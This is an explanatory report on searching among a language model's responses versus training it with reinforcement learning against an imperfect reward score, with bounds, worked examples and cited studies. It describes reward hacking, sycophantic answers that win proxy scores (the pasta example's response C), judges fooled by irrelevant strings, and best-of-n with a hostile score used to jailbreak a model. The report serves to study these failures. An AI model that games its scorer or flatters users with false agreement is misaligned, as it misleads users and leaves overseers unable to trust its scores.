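# Searching for better responses at answer time instead of training against a proxy score

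## Two ways to use an imperfect score: training and search

A language model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each at random according to the probabilities it computes for every possible next token. The same prompt can therefore produce different responses, some better than others. Anyone who can score these responses can use the scores to get better ones in two ways. They can train the model further to make high-scoring responses more likely, or they can leave the model unchanged, generate many responses, and search among them for one that scores well. Both methods depend on the scores, which are often wrong, and researchers disagree about whether these errors harm search less than training.

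The numbers in this example are invented. A user asks, "Water boils hotter up a mountain, right? How should I change the cooking time for my pasta?" Water actually boils at a lower temperature up a mountain, so the pasta needs longer. The model writes four responses, and an automatic scorer and a cook who knows the physics each mark them out of ten.

| | Response | Automatic scorer | Cook |
|---|---|---|---|
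| A | "It boils cooler up there, so cook the pasta a few minutes longer." | 7 | 9 |
| B | "I may be wrong, but I think it boils cooler. Add a few minutes." | 5 | 8 |
| C | Four friendly paragraphs that open with "You're right!" and advise a shorter time | 9 | 1 |
| D | "Pasta comes in many shapes." | 2 | 2 |

Whoever returns the top-scored response returns C, the worst of the four.

The automatic scorer's number is the proxy score, the imperfect number that a search or a training run raises. The cook's number is the true score, which measures the quality people actually want. In ordinary use nobody has the true score, so experimenters substitute either a known answer or the score from a large "gold" reward model, which they treat as the truth. Response C is an exploit, meaning a response that scores high because of an error in the scorer. The base model is the unchanged model that wrote all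 four responses. It has often had some training on example conversations already, and "base" only means that nobody has trained it to raise this particular score.

### Where scores come from, and why they err

For open-ended text the usual scorer is a reward model, a language model that outputs one number where an ordinary one would output more text. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built one at OpenAI for summaries of Reddit posts. Paid labellers read a post and two summaries and picked the better summary, 64,832 times in all. The researchers then took a language model that could already summarise, attached a layer with a single output, and trained it to make this quantity small:

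loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here x is the post, y₁ is the summary the labeller picked, y₂ is the other summary, r is the model's score, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns the gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance that a person would pick the first summary, and a gap of 2 means an 88% chance. The probability depends only on the gap, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary.

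Some of the error is there before any training starts. The researchers on that project agreed with one another about 73% of the time on which summary was better, so the labels are noisy even when careful people make them. The model also has limited capacity and is trained on a fairly small set of comparisons from a narrow range of texts, so it can learn features that only correlated with quality in that range. Length is the best-known example. When labellers made small edits to improve a summary, Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% rate at which a separate group of people preferred it. When the improving edit made the summary shorter, the rates were 62.6% for the model and 76.4% for people.

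Length would be easy to deal with if it were pure noise. It isn't: longer answers often do hold more information, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) treats part of the link between length and reward as legitimate for that reason. Attempts to remove the link can overshoot. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, among them the leader of a standard ranking at the time. On grade-school maths an older model favoured wordy correct answers, while several newer ones, whose makers had curated the data against wordiness, penalised them, sometimes enough to put a concise wrong answer above a wordy right one. All five scored a blunt wrong answer above the same wrong answer with a hedge in front, and their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer was the hedged one. (That is what happened to response B.)

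Response C has a counterpart too. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) took questions in which the user states a false belief, generated 64 responses that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. The paper attributes this to the people who label the data. If raters on the whole prefer being agreed with, a reward model that fits their ratings perfectly will also score agreement higher, and more data of the same kind would not help.

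When a response can be right or wrong, developers prefer a verifier, which judges whether the response, or a single step in it, is correct. Some verifiers are programs that compare a final number with the answer key, run code against tests, or check a formal proof. Others are language models acting as judges, which can fail badly. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that a wide range of judge models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4, accepted strings unrelated to the task as correct answers. Programs can fail by checking less than their programmers intended. For example, if a function should sort any list but the tests try only three, a function that merely stores the sorted versions of those three lists will pass.

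### Training against the score

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training that changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities, so that its responses earn a higher proxy score. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used, one round goes like this:

1. The current model writes a response y to a prompt x.
2. The reward model scores the finished response.
3. The program subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The reward becomes R = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π_base(y|x) ], where π(y|x) is the probability that the current model gives to the response, π_base(y|x) the probability that the starting model gave it, and β the price of drift.
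4. An algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the weights so that responses with better-than-expected reward become more likely and the others less.
5. The changed model writes the next responses.

The penalty discourages the model from collapsing onto one style of answer and keeps its responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

In practice, such training only approximates its ideal result, a model π* for which π*(y|x) is proportional to π_base(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). This is the base model with every response reweighted by an exponential of its score. If one response scores two points above another, its relative odds are multiplied by about 7.4 when β = 1 and by about 55 when β = 0.5.

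Training against a score requires a lot of computation up front. Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor) to train a model with 6.7 billion weights. After that, the model needs to generate only one response per prompt.

### Searching with the score

The simplest search is best-of-n, which draws n responses independently from the base model, scores each one, and returns the highest-scoring one. The pasta table shows best-of-4.

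Best-of-n also reweights the base model's responses, but by a different rule. If U is the fraction of the base model's responses that score no higher than a given one, best-of-n multiplies that response's probability by about n·Uⁿ⁻¹. Shapira and colleagues derive their results on best-of-n from this weighting. With n = 16, a response at the 99th percentile becomes about 14 times as likely, and a median one about 1/2,000 as likely. Only the ranking of the scores matters. If a glitch made the scorer give response C 900 points out of ten, best-of-n would treat it exactly as it treats a 9, whereas the exponential in the RL formula would become enormous.

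Best-of-n draws all n responses from the base model, so it can only return what that model already writes. Coverage is the probability that the base model gives to the responses we want. If the model writes a correct proof once in ten thousand tries, sixteen draws will almost always miss it, however good the verifier is.

Best-of-n also wastes effort, because it finishes responses that were hopeless from the first sentence. Tree search builds responses in segments, scores the unfinished versions and spends further compute on the promising ones. Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *TreeBoN*, give a clean example. Their usual setting has 128 candidates, four layers and four children per surviving candidate. For responses of up to 384 tokens the loop runs as follows:

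1. Generate 128 openings of 96 tokens each.
2. Score these partial responses.
3. Keep the best 32 and drop the rest.
4. Branch: have the base model continue each survivor in four different ways, which makes 128 again.
5. Repeat the scoring, pruning and branching until the responses have had all four segments, then score the complete responses with the reward model and return the top one.

The search generates as many tokens as best-of-128. One prompt asks whether people in medieval times caught unicorns easily. Openings such as "Yes, unicorns were..." lead to poor responses, so the search drops them after the first segment and uses the saved tokens to continue openings that point out that unicorns are mythical.

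The method then depends on the scores in step 2, but ordinary reward models are poor at scoring partial responses because they learned from finished ones. Qiu and colleagues found little correlation between a reward model's score for the first third of a long response and its score for the whole. They therefore use a second model, trained on preferences by direct preference optimization (a method that adjusts a language model on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model). For each token, they take the log of the ratio between the probability this model gives it and the probability the base model gives it, then add these up, with less weight on later tokens. A high sum means that preference training made this opening more likely. GPT-4, as judge, preferred TreeBoN's response to that of best-of-128 in about 60–65% of cases at equal compute. However, the judge is itself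 a proxy, and each test used only 100 prompts.

Monte Carlo tree search, which comes from game-playing programs, is more patient. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, survey its uses with language models. The tree's nodes are usually partial solutions, and each round has four phases:

1. Select. Starting from the root, follow the branch with the best sum of its average value so far and a bonus for having had few visits.
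2. Expand. At the end of that path, have the model write one or more next steps.
3. Evaluate. Score the new node, either directly with a process reward model (one that scores intermediate steps) or by completing the solution and checking the outcome.
4. Back up. Pass the value up the path and update the average of every node on it.

The survey lists 16 to 128 such rounds as typical for mathematics. TreeBoN never revisits an opening it has pruned. Monte Carlo tree search can return to a neglected branch when the favoured one starts to score poorly, so one bad score does less harm, provided later scores correct it.

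### What stays behind afterwards

RL changes the model's weights. Suppose that during training the model produces a few responses like C and the reward model scores them highly. The update makes the model more likely to agree with users, not only about pasta but also when the next person asks about a medicine. Search leaves the weights unchanged, so returning C to one user doesn't affect how the base model responds to the next prompt. Wei and colleagues describe the reward in RL as durable and the reward in search as transient. But the scorer also stays the same, so search can repeat the mistake on any prompt where the base model happens to write something like C.

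Distillation blurs the line between search and training, because it trains a model to produce directly what a search over its responses would have selected. Developers do this routinely. Qiu and colleagues mention, for example, that Meta used best-of-n selections as training data for Llama 3. This training puts whatever the search picked into the model's weights, including responses that exploit flaws in the score.

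To compare the two routes, researchers need a measure of how far each has moved from the base model. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_base) = Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / π_base(y) ]

The KL divergence is computed by taking the responses that the new procedure returns, finding how many times more likely each one is under that procedure than under the base model, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and zero means that nothing has changed. For best-of-n, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula log n − (n−1)/n, which gives the value without any measurement. The value grows very slowly with n, from 0.64 nats for n = 4 to about 6 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000.

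The pasta example shows that the KL figure alone doesn't reveal whether the true score rises or falls. Suppose the base model writes only those four responses, A 40% of the time, B 30%, C 5% and D 25%. Best-of-4 then returns C 19% of the time, at a KL of about 0.55 nats (slightly below the formula's value, which assumes that no two draws coincide). Best-of-64 returns C 96% of the time. The average true score is 6.6 with one draw, 7.4 with four and 1.3 with 64. In the literature, overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy score still rises while the true score falls.

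### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that cause this.

- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus some noise, and whoever picks the highest proxy picks high noise along with it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the case of a basketball team that drafts players by height alone.
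- Extremal: selection leads into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Gao and colleagues imagine a reward model whose training data contained only answers short enough that longer was always better, and which goes on rewarding length far past that point.
- Causal: someone intervenes in a way that moves the proxy without moving the goal. A teacher who changes the test scores has taught nobody anything.
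- Adversarial: an agent with different goals games the measure. The stock example (perhaps a legend) is colonial India, where the British authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

These categories don't map neatly onto language models. Gao and colleagues call one kind of length error "causal". Informative answers are both longer and better, so the reward model scores length, and picking longer answers then doesn't make them better. But Manheim and Garrabrant reserve that label for interventions, and say that selecting on a misunderstood correlation gives the regressional or extremal kind. By their definition, best-of-n never produces the causal form, because it picks among texts that the base model writes anyway. RL arguably can, since it changes how the model writes.

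In the strict sense, "adversarial" optimisation requires an agent with goals of its own, and Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak for that. Discussions of training and search often use the word more loosely, for any process that earns reward by finding the scorer's mistakes, whether or not anything intends it. RL can fit this looser description. An exploit turns up by chance and scores well, the update makes it more common, and the next batch contains more of it along with variations, some of which score higher still. In best-of-n, the scores of earlier responses don't influence how the model writes later ones. Tree search lies between the two, because scores determine which openings the model continues, but their influence ends when that response is finished.

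## The argument that search exploits a score less

In the pasta example, the base model writes response C 5% of the time. It learned to agree with people from the text it was trained on, not from the automatic scorer. Search doesn't change that 5%, however often it returns C, and the argument for search over training depends on this.

Researchers at FAR AI, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, set out the underlying idea in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). They divide a scheme for building a safe AI system into a main system, which will act in the world, and helper models, such as a reward model, which train or check the main system. They assume that every helper has exploitable errors, and then consider how able the main system is to find those errors and how much incentive it has to do so. The "adversary" that exploits the errors can be as simple as the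 optimisation routine that adjusts the main system's weights.

With RL on a reward model the incentive is high, since raising the helper's output is the training objective. Imitation learning trains the main system to reproduce examples of human behaviour, so fooling a helper gains it nothing. The closest it comes to an exploit is overfitting (copying the examples too literally), which the researchers consider fairly benign. They rate five approaches:

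| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight (AI systems help people judge the main system, for example by debating) | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification (an imitator consults copies of itself, and a new model learns from the results) | High | Low | Medium |
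| Auditing tools (tests and inspection, with no training signal) | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

These ratings are the researchers' own judgement. They call the table a "subjective risk matrix", and no measurements stand behind it.

The last row is probably the closest to search at answer time, which none of the rows covers. An auditing tool supplies no training signal, but the researchers point out that developers still put some optimization pressure on it if they use its verdicts to decide which training runs to abort or adjust. Best-of-n filters responses by score in much the same way. By that reasoning, search puts some pressure on the scorer, but less than RL does.

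A model trained purely by imitation can perform only about as well as the people it imitates. FAR AI's researchers therefore suggest starting from such a model and letting developers "choose how much additional optimization pressure to exert". Developers can add pressure through RL with a KL penalty, or by sampling N responses and keeping the best. The researchers favour sampling because Gao and colleagues had found it about as effective as RL while staying closer to the base model, though they concede that a large N takes too much compute.

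### A proposal to search an untuned model

*Proposal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and suggests replacing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with Monte Carlo tree search over a language model that has had no fine-tuning. RLHF uses reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on people's preferences.

The design treats a conversation as a game that ends when the human gives the agent a score. The agent's moves are the symbols of a compressed message. A compression scheme built on the language model gives likely messages short codes and unlikely ones long codes, so a message with probability 1/8 takes about three bits. Random bits therefore tend to decode to text the model would be likely to write, and the search wastes little effort on gibberish. The search also samples the human's replies from the same model and uses it to predict the final score.

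The post's author mainly wanted clarity. An RLHF model's goal is hard to determine, whereas this agent's goal is simply to maximise the score. That makes it resemble AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises reward using ideal (and uncomputable) predictions. The author hoped that problems found in the search agent would serve as warnings about RLHF models, which researchers should presume have the same problems until someone shows otherwise. So the post doesn't claim that search exploits scores less, but it does make one part of that argument when it warns that fine-tuning the language model on the agent's own messages risks training a powerful agent into the weights. The agent also plans across the whole conversation, while RLHF usually optimises only the next reply. The author suggested having the user score every message if that seemed safer.

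One commenter replied that the agent would be very dangerous if it worked, and that we are lucky present systems make such poor agents. Another answered that it only navigates text, which a third found unconvincing. Someone doubted that Monte Carlo tree search was the right algorithm and preferred an old-fashioned planning program that calls a language model for its steps. In the most useful reply, a commenter said the proposal is very close to what RLHF already does, because a model tuned that way acts as if it had an "improbability budget", measured against the base model, that it can use to steer text towards reward.

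On that view, search and RL differ in how much of the budget they use, which the post measures in bits. Best-of-16 uses at most four bits, because it can make a response at most 16 times as likely. A tree search that can choose every symbol of a 40-bit message could use all 40 bits and return something the base model writes about once in a trillion tries.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, gains from search because it searches a perfect simulator of its game. But a commenter on another LessWrong post, *Planning in LLMs insights from AlphaGo*, expected a language-model search judged by an oversight model to end up exploiting that model, as RLHF does with enough optimization. The language model's guess at the human's score in the tree-search proposal could be exploited in the same way.

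### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had already worked out what a deliberately limited optimiser could guarantee. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her design, the quantilizer. A quantilizer needs a trusted distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. In MIRI's example, an agent without this limit that is told to make money on the stock market may crash the market in the process. Human traders rarely crash the market, so an agent that picks at random from the top tenth of plausible trades will seldom do so either.

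The guarantee has a short proof. Write D(a) for the probability of action a under the trusted distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. Actions in the top fraction get Q(a) = D(a)/q, actions below it get zero, and an action that straddles the cutoff gets whatever probability remains. So Q(a) never exceeds D(a)/q. Now let c(a) ≥ 0 be a cost that the utility function leaves out. Then

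expected cost = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)·c(a)

Picking from the top 10% does at most ten times as much harm on average as the trusted distribution, and picking from the top 1% does at most a hundred times as much. These bounds hold even if nobody knows what the harm is. Taylor proved that the quantilizer is the best strategy under such a limit. *When to use quantilization* explains that if no action may become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution, raising the best actions to that limit, in order, until the probabilities add up to 1 gives the most utility.

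In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) worked out when the guarantee fails. He splits the true score into the proxy score plus an unknown remainder, and assumes that the remainder is tolerable on average over the human demonstrations. If the remainder has an upper limit, the proxy can overrate actions by any amount but underrate them only by a limited amount, and quantilizing gives the best guarantee available. Without an upper limit, a tolerable average can hide disastrous high-ranked actions, because low-ranked actions that are far better than their proxy scores may offset them. The quantilizer then discards the good actions and keeps the disastrous ones. Only pure imitation has a guarantee in that case.

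Carey also ran experiments on three games with misleading rewards. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and the RL agent duly leaned forward and fell over. The RL agents gamed the reward in all three games, and the quantilizers, which learned by imitating only the best-scoring human attempts, did better on the true score each time. Against plain imitation the record was poorer. The top-1% quantilizer clearly beat it with the hopping robot, but in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitating everybody. Much of their advantage over RL therefore came from imitation, and selection added little to it. (The one game where the theory promised a guarantee, video pinball, wasn't the one where quantilizing worked best.)

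FAR AI's researchers describe quantilizers as sampling N times and picking the best, which is really best-of-n. The two are close relatives, as this arithmetic for a large set of responses with no tied scores shows:

| | Quantilizer, top 10% | Best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Most that any response's probability can grow | 10 times | 10 times |
| Growth for a response just above the 90th percentile | 10 times | 3.9 times |
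| Chance of returning something below the top tenth | 0% | 35% |
| Average percentile of the returned response | 95 | 91 |
| KL from the base model | 2.30 nats | 1.40 nats |

The quantilizer treats everything in the top tenth alike, whereas best-of-10 favours the very top and sometimes returns a mediocre response because all ten it drew were mediocre. The difference is larger with more samples. Picking at random among the best 100 of 1,000 responses still makes any given response at most 10 times as likely as in a single draw, while best-of-1,000 can make it up to 1,000 times as likely. *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests approximating a quantilizer by drawing N examples and choosing at random from the top 1/N of them. Taken literally, that leaves only the best example, which makes it easy to confuse a quantilizer with best-of-N.

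### The limit on what best-of-n can return

Call some set of responses bad, and let p be the probability that the base model writes one of them on a given prompt. Best-of-n can only return a bad response if at least one of its n draws is bad. The probability of that is 1 − (1−p)ⁿ, which is never more than np. So

P(best-of-n returns a bad response) ≤ n·p

The proof doesn't depend on the scorer, so the bound holds even if the scorer is broken or was designed to give bad responses the highest scores. If p is one in a million, best-of-16 returns a bad response with probability at most 16 in a million.

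The same limit applies to each individual response. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability that best-of-n returns a response y as Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ, where F is the probability that one draw from the base model scores no higher than y and F⁻ is the probability that it scores strictly lower. The base model's probability of writing y is F − F⁻, and factoring the expression shows that best-of-n multiplies this probability by at most n.

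In the pasta example, p is 5%. For best-of-4, the bound is 20% and the true figure is 19%, so the bound is nearly exact when the scorer ranks the bad response highest. For best-of-64, the bound is 320%, and the search returns C 96% of the time. The bound rules out nothing once n reaches 1/p, because it is then at least 100%.

The KL formula follows from the weighting n·uⁿ⁻¹ in the first section, where u is a response's percentile among the base model's responses, from 0 to 1. (The best of n draws lands below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, and the weighting is the slope of that curve.) Averaging the logarithm of the weighting over the returned responses gives

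KL = log n + (n−1) · E[log u] = log n − (n−1)/n

The last step uses the fact that log u averages −1/n for the best of n draws.

| n | Largest growth in probability | KL | Ceiling for a one-in-a-million response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 times | 0.64 nats | 0.0004% |
| 64 | 64 times | 3.17 nats | 0.0064% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 times | 5.91 nats | 0.1% |

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula gives only an upper limit on the KL divergence. For example, if a model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability and 1 scores higher, best-of-n approaches always answering 1 as n grows. The KL therefore never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing. The formula is accurate when n times the base model's probability of the returned response is small, which is usually true for long texts.

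### Why ordinary RL has no such limit

RL with a KL penalty aims to reweight responses exponentially by score, so the size of a scoring error matters. Suppose a glitch gives a one-in-a-million response a score 20 points above everything else, and the KL penalty coefficient β is 1. The reweighting multiplies that response's odds by about 485 million, so a model that reaches this target writes it more than 99% of the time. Best-of-16 makes it at most 16 times as likely, however large the error.

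Real training runs fall short of the ideal, and a run that never samples the glitch can't reinforce it directly. But a run samples far more than 16 responses, and training on each batch makes responses like its high-scoring ones more likely in the next. PPO restrains the change from each update but doesn't limit the total change over many updates.

A trained model can have the same KL as best-of-n and still return a rare response far more often, because KL is an average and the np bound limits the worst case. Suppose best-of-64 and a trained model both have a KL of 3.17 nats. If a response has a one-in-a-million chance under the original model, the np bound means best-of-64 returns it at most 0.0064% of the time. The trained model could return it 27% of the time at the same KL, with all other responses in their original proportions.

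Developers can restore a limit in RL by clipping the scores. If the clipped scores span a range of width R, the ideal RL solution multiplies no probability by more than e^(R/β), which is about 20 for R = 3 and β = 1. Developers can also keep correcting the scorer as the model changes. A commenter under *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* valued the KL penalty mainly because it slows the model's changes enough for the reward model to keep up. FAR AI's researchers agree that human corrections during training help, but they see a significant risk that the main system finds exploits faster than people can supply corrections. Best-of-n needs neither measure for its limit to hold, because the limit follows from how the procedure samples.

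### Two ways the bound weakens

The factor of n applies only to plain best-of-n with a fixed base model. For tree search and repeated distillation, the factor is much larger. The calculations in this subsection were done for this report and do not come from published work.

In the simplest tree search, the base model writes k candidate segments at each of L steps, and the search keeps the highest-scoring one. It generates kL segments, the same number of tokens as k full responses. Without pruning, the search would produce k first segments, k continuations of each, and so on, giving kᴸ complete responses. Each of these, taken alone, would be an ordinary draw from the base model, and the search always returns one of them. So if the base model gives a bad response with probability p, the search does so with probability at most kᴸ·p. With k = 4 and L = 8, the factor kᴸ is 65,536, compared with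 4 for best-of-4, which generates the same number of tokens.

TreeBoN starts with 128 openings and branches four ways in each of three rounds, so its factor is 128 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 8,192, compared with 128 for best-of-128.

The larger factor only matters for exploits that build up gradually. Suppose a response has eight paragraphs, and each has a 25% chance of leaning a little further towards a user's false belief. All eight lean that way in about one in 65,536 of the base model's responses. If each lean raises the score, step-by-step search with four candidates per paragraph returns the fully slanted response 4.8% of the time, whereas best-of-4 returns it 0.006% of the time. If the exploit is instead a single odd sentence that wrongly earns a high score, and it is equally rare at every step, the search makes it about k times as likely, as best-of-k would.

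The same compounding is why people use tree search, since a long correct proof also builds up gradually. Beirami and colleagues note that choosing the best candidate one block at a time reaches similar trade-offs between reward and KL with about a tenth of the samples. But KL understates the worst-case change. In the example with k = 4 and L = 8, KL is at most 8 × 0.64, or about 5.1 nats, roughly the same as for best-of-440.

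Repeated distillation compounds the effect of best-of-n. Best-of-n returns a response at or below percentile u of the original model's scores with probability uⁿ. If a new model is trained to reproduce that distribution exactly, running best-of-n on it with the same scorer changes the probability to (uⁿ)ⁿ, or u to the power n². After T rounds the exponent is nᵀ, which is exactly best-of-nᵀ on the original model. With n = 16 and T = 4, this is equivalent to best-of-65,536, even though each round draws only 16 responses per prompt.

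After four rounds, the model would give a top-scoring response about 6% of the time, even if the original model gave it only one time in a million. This drift is easy to miss, because a team that compares each new model only with the previous one measures a KL divergence of at most 1.84 nats per round. The divergence from the original model can reach 10.1 nats, more than four times 1.84, because KL divergences from successive rounds don't simply add up.

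To save computation, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* suggests distilling best-of-n into a model. A single exact distillation keeps the factor of n, but repeating it against one fixed scorer turns it into the kind of training that search was meant to avoid. Real distillation is never exact, and developers may correct the scorer between rounds, in which case the identity no longer applies, but repeated distillation against a fixed scorer still moves toward that kind of training.

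Quantilizers have the same problem with repetition. *Explained simply quantilizers* mentions an agent that quantilizes each day of stock trading separately, where correlations between the days can compound into something worse. At q = 0.1, a particular ten-day plan can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the trusted distribution.

### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes a benign base model, meaning one that seldom writes the bad responses in question. MIRI gives the same warning about quantilizers, whose behaviour depends heavily on the choice of trusted distribution. The np bound is useful only when p, the base model's chance of writing a bad response, is small, and the bound doesn't ensure that it is. p is presumably tiny for bizarre exploits, such as a string of nonsense that happens to score 900, but not for flattery. People often agree with one another's mistakes, a model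 that imitates people will too, and Shapira and colleagues found reward models that preferred such agreement on a good share of prompts. If p is 5%, np reaches 1 at n = 20, and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

Small values of p are also hard to confirm. A tester who sees no bad response in 3,000 samples can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that p is below about one in a thousand, so best-of-16 could still return a bad response up to 1.6% of the time. And p depends on the prompt, which users choose. Beirami and colleagues point out that best-of-n with a hostile score can be used to jailbreak a model, or get it to produce forbidden responses. An attacker who keeps resampling also benefits from the factor of n.

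The assumption of a modest n conflicts with the reason for searching, because the np bound applies to good responses as well as bad ones. If the model rarely produces a good response, a small search is unlikely to find one. Raising n to find rare successes raises the bound on rare exploits by the same factor. A reliable verifier reduces this problem by ranking the proof first and the exploit low, but then the safety comes from the verifier rather than the search.

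Finally, the argument holds only if nobody trains on the responses that search selects, though developers routinely do. A developer who does this is still using search, but the p measured on the original model no longer applies to the next one.

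## What can be proved about searching with an imperfect score

Best-of-n returns an exploit at most n times as often as the base model writes one. This bound limits the harm from a search, but whether the search is worth running also depends on how much ordinary responses improve as n grows.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose that the true scores of a base model's responses follow a standard normal distribution (average 0, standard deviation 1), and that the scorer adds an independent error with the same distribution. True score and error then contribute equally to the spread of proxy scores, so a response with proxy score u has an average true score of u/2. Let mₙ be the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, which is 1.54 for n = 10 and 2.51 for n = 100. The response that best-of-n selects has an expected proxy score of √2·mₙ and an expected true score of half that.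 Half of the expected gain in proxy score therefore comes from scorer error, but the expected true score still rises with every extra draw.

Now let one response in 1,000 be an exploit with a proxy score of 10 and a true score of −5. Ordinary responses practically never score 10, so best-of-n returns an exploit whenever it draws one. The probability of that is q = 1 − 0.999ⁿ, and the expected true score becomes

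(1 − q)·mₙ/√2 − 5q

| n | Chance of drawing an exploit | Expected proxy score | Expected true score without exploits | Expected true score with exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 4.9% | 3.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.2 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 8.0 | 2.3 | −2.3 |

(The proxy column includes the exploits.) The true score peaks at about n = 43, because the benefit of an extra draw shrinks while its risk hardly changes. One more draw raises the expected quality of the ordinary winner by about 0.034 at n = 10, 0.0066 at n = 43, and 0.0025 at n = 100. Each draw also has a one-in-1,000 chance of replacing a winner worth about 1.5 with an exploit worth −5, which lowers the expected true score by about 0.0066. Past n = 43, this loss is larger than the gain. The peak is fairly flat, and any n from 30 to 60 does almost as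 well.

Tests on random pairs of responses would hardly reveal these exploits. Without them the scorer ranks 25% of pairs wrongly, and with them 25.15%.

RL does worse on this example, at least in its ideal form. The best penalty coefficient, β ≈ 3.2, gives an expected true score of only 0.2. A smaller β gives the exploit's score of 10 too much weight, and a larger β leaves the probabilities of the other responses nearly unchanged. Clipping proxy scores at 4 raises the best RL result to about 1.1, close to the 1.3 from best-of-n. So search does better here mostly because it uses only the order of the scores, not their size.

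### A floor under every method

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, looked for results that hold for every scorer of a given average accuracy. They consider one prompt at a time and use three quantities:

- Regret compares the search with a comparator, meaning some better way of answering the prompt, such as a model that gives only correct answers. It is the comparator's expected true score minus that of the search.
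- Scorer error, ε², is the average of (proxy score − true score)² over the base model's responses.
- The coverage coefficient, C, is the average of π*(y)/π_base(y) over the comparator's responses, where π*(y) is the probability that the comparator gives to a response and π_base(y) is the base model's.

A large C means poor coverage. If the base model answers correctly 1% of the time and the comparator gives only those correct answers, in the same proportions, each is 100 times as likely under the comparator, so C = 100.

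Their lower bound holds for every method and every C from 16 up to the largest value the base model allows. In each case there is a true score, a scorer with error ε² and a comparator with coefficient at most C such that

regret ≥ ¼·√(C·ε²)

If true scores lie between 0 and 1, the scorer is typically off by a tenth of that scale (ε = 0.1), and C = 100, then the bound is ¼·√(100 × 0.01) = 0.25. For any method, however much computation it uses, there is a scorer of this accuracy with which it loses at least a quarter of the scale.

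An example shows how a scorer with so small an average error can do this. Suppose 1% of the base model's responses are correct and have a true score of 1, while the rest have a true score of 0. A scorer that gives every response 0 is right 99% of the time and off by 1 the rest of the time, so its mean squared error is 0.01. Because it scores all responses the same, searching with it does no better than a single draw and loses 0.99, well above the guaranteed 0.25.

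The worst-case bound depends on the assumption that a scorer's errors may fall anywhere, including on the responses that matter. Real scorers have no adversary placing their errors, so they can do better than this bound. But their accuracy on typical responses doesn't rule out large errors on the few that a search would select.

The floor also gives no reason to prefer search to training. The proof assumes only that the method has no information about the true score beyond the base model and the scorer, which is also true of training against the same fixed scorer. Huang and colleagues note that the ideal result of RL with a KL penalty can fail to reach the floor's rate no matter how β is chosen, and they prove that best-of-n can fail to reach it too.

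### How close best-of-n comes

Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely as before, so its own coverage coefficient is at most n. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the scorer's average error on the responses of any method with coefficient C is at most √(C·ε²). For best-of-n this gives √(n·ε²). (In the illustration ε² is about 1.22, and the limit at n = 1,000 is 35, while the proxy score actually exceeds the true score by about 10.)

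Huang and colleagues combine this with the chance of missing good responses. If scores run from 0 to R and n is at least a constant times C·log(R/ε), then, up to constant factors,

regret ≤ R·C·log(R/ε)/n + √(n·ε²)

The fraction with n in the denominator is the regret from drawing too few responses to match the comparator. It falls as n grows, while √(n·ε²), the regret from the scorer's mistakes, rises. The two balance when n is about (R·C·log(R/ε)/ε)^(2/3), which makes the total regret proportional to ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. The floor is proportional to ε. If developers make the scorer's typical error 1,000 times smaller, the floor falls by a factor of 1,000, but the regret guaranteed for best-of-n falls by a factor of only about 100.

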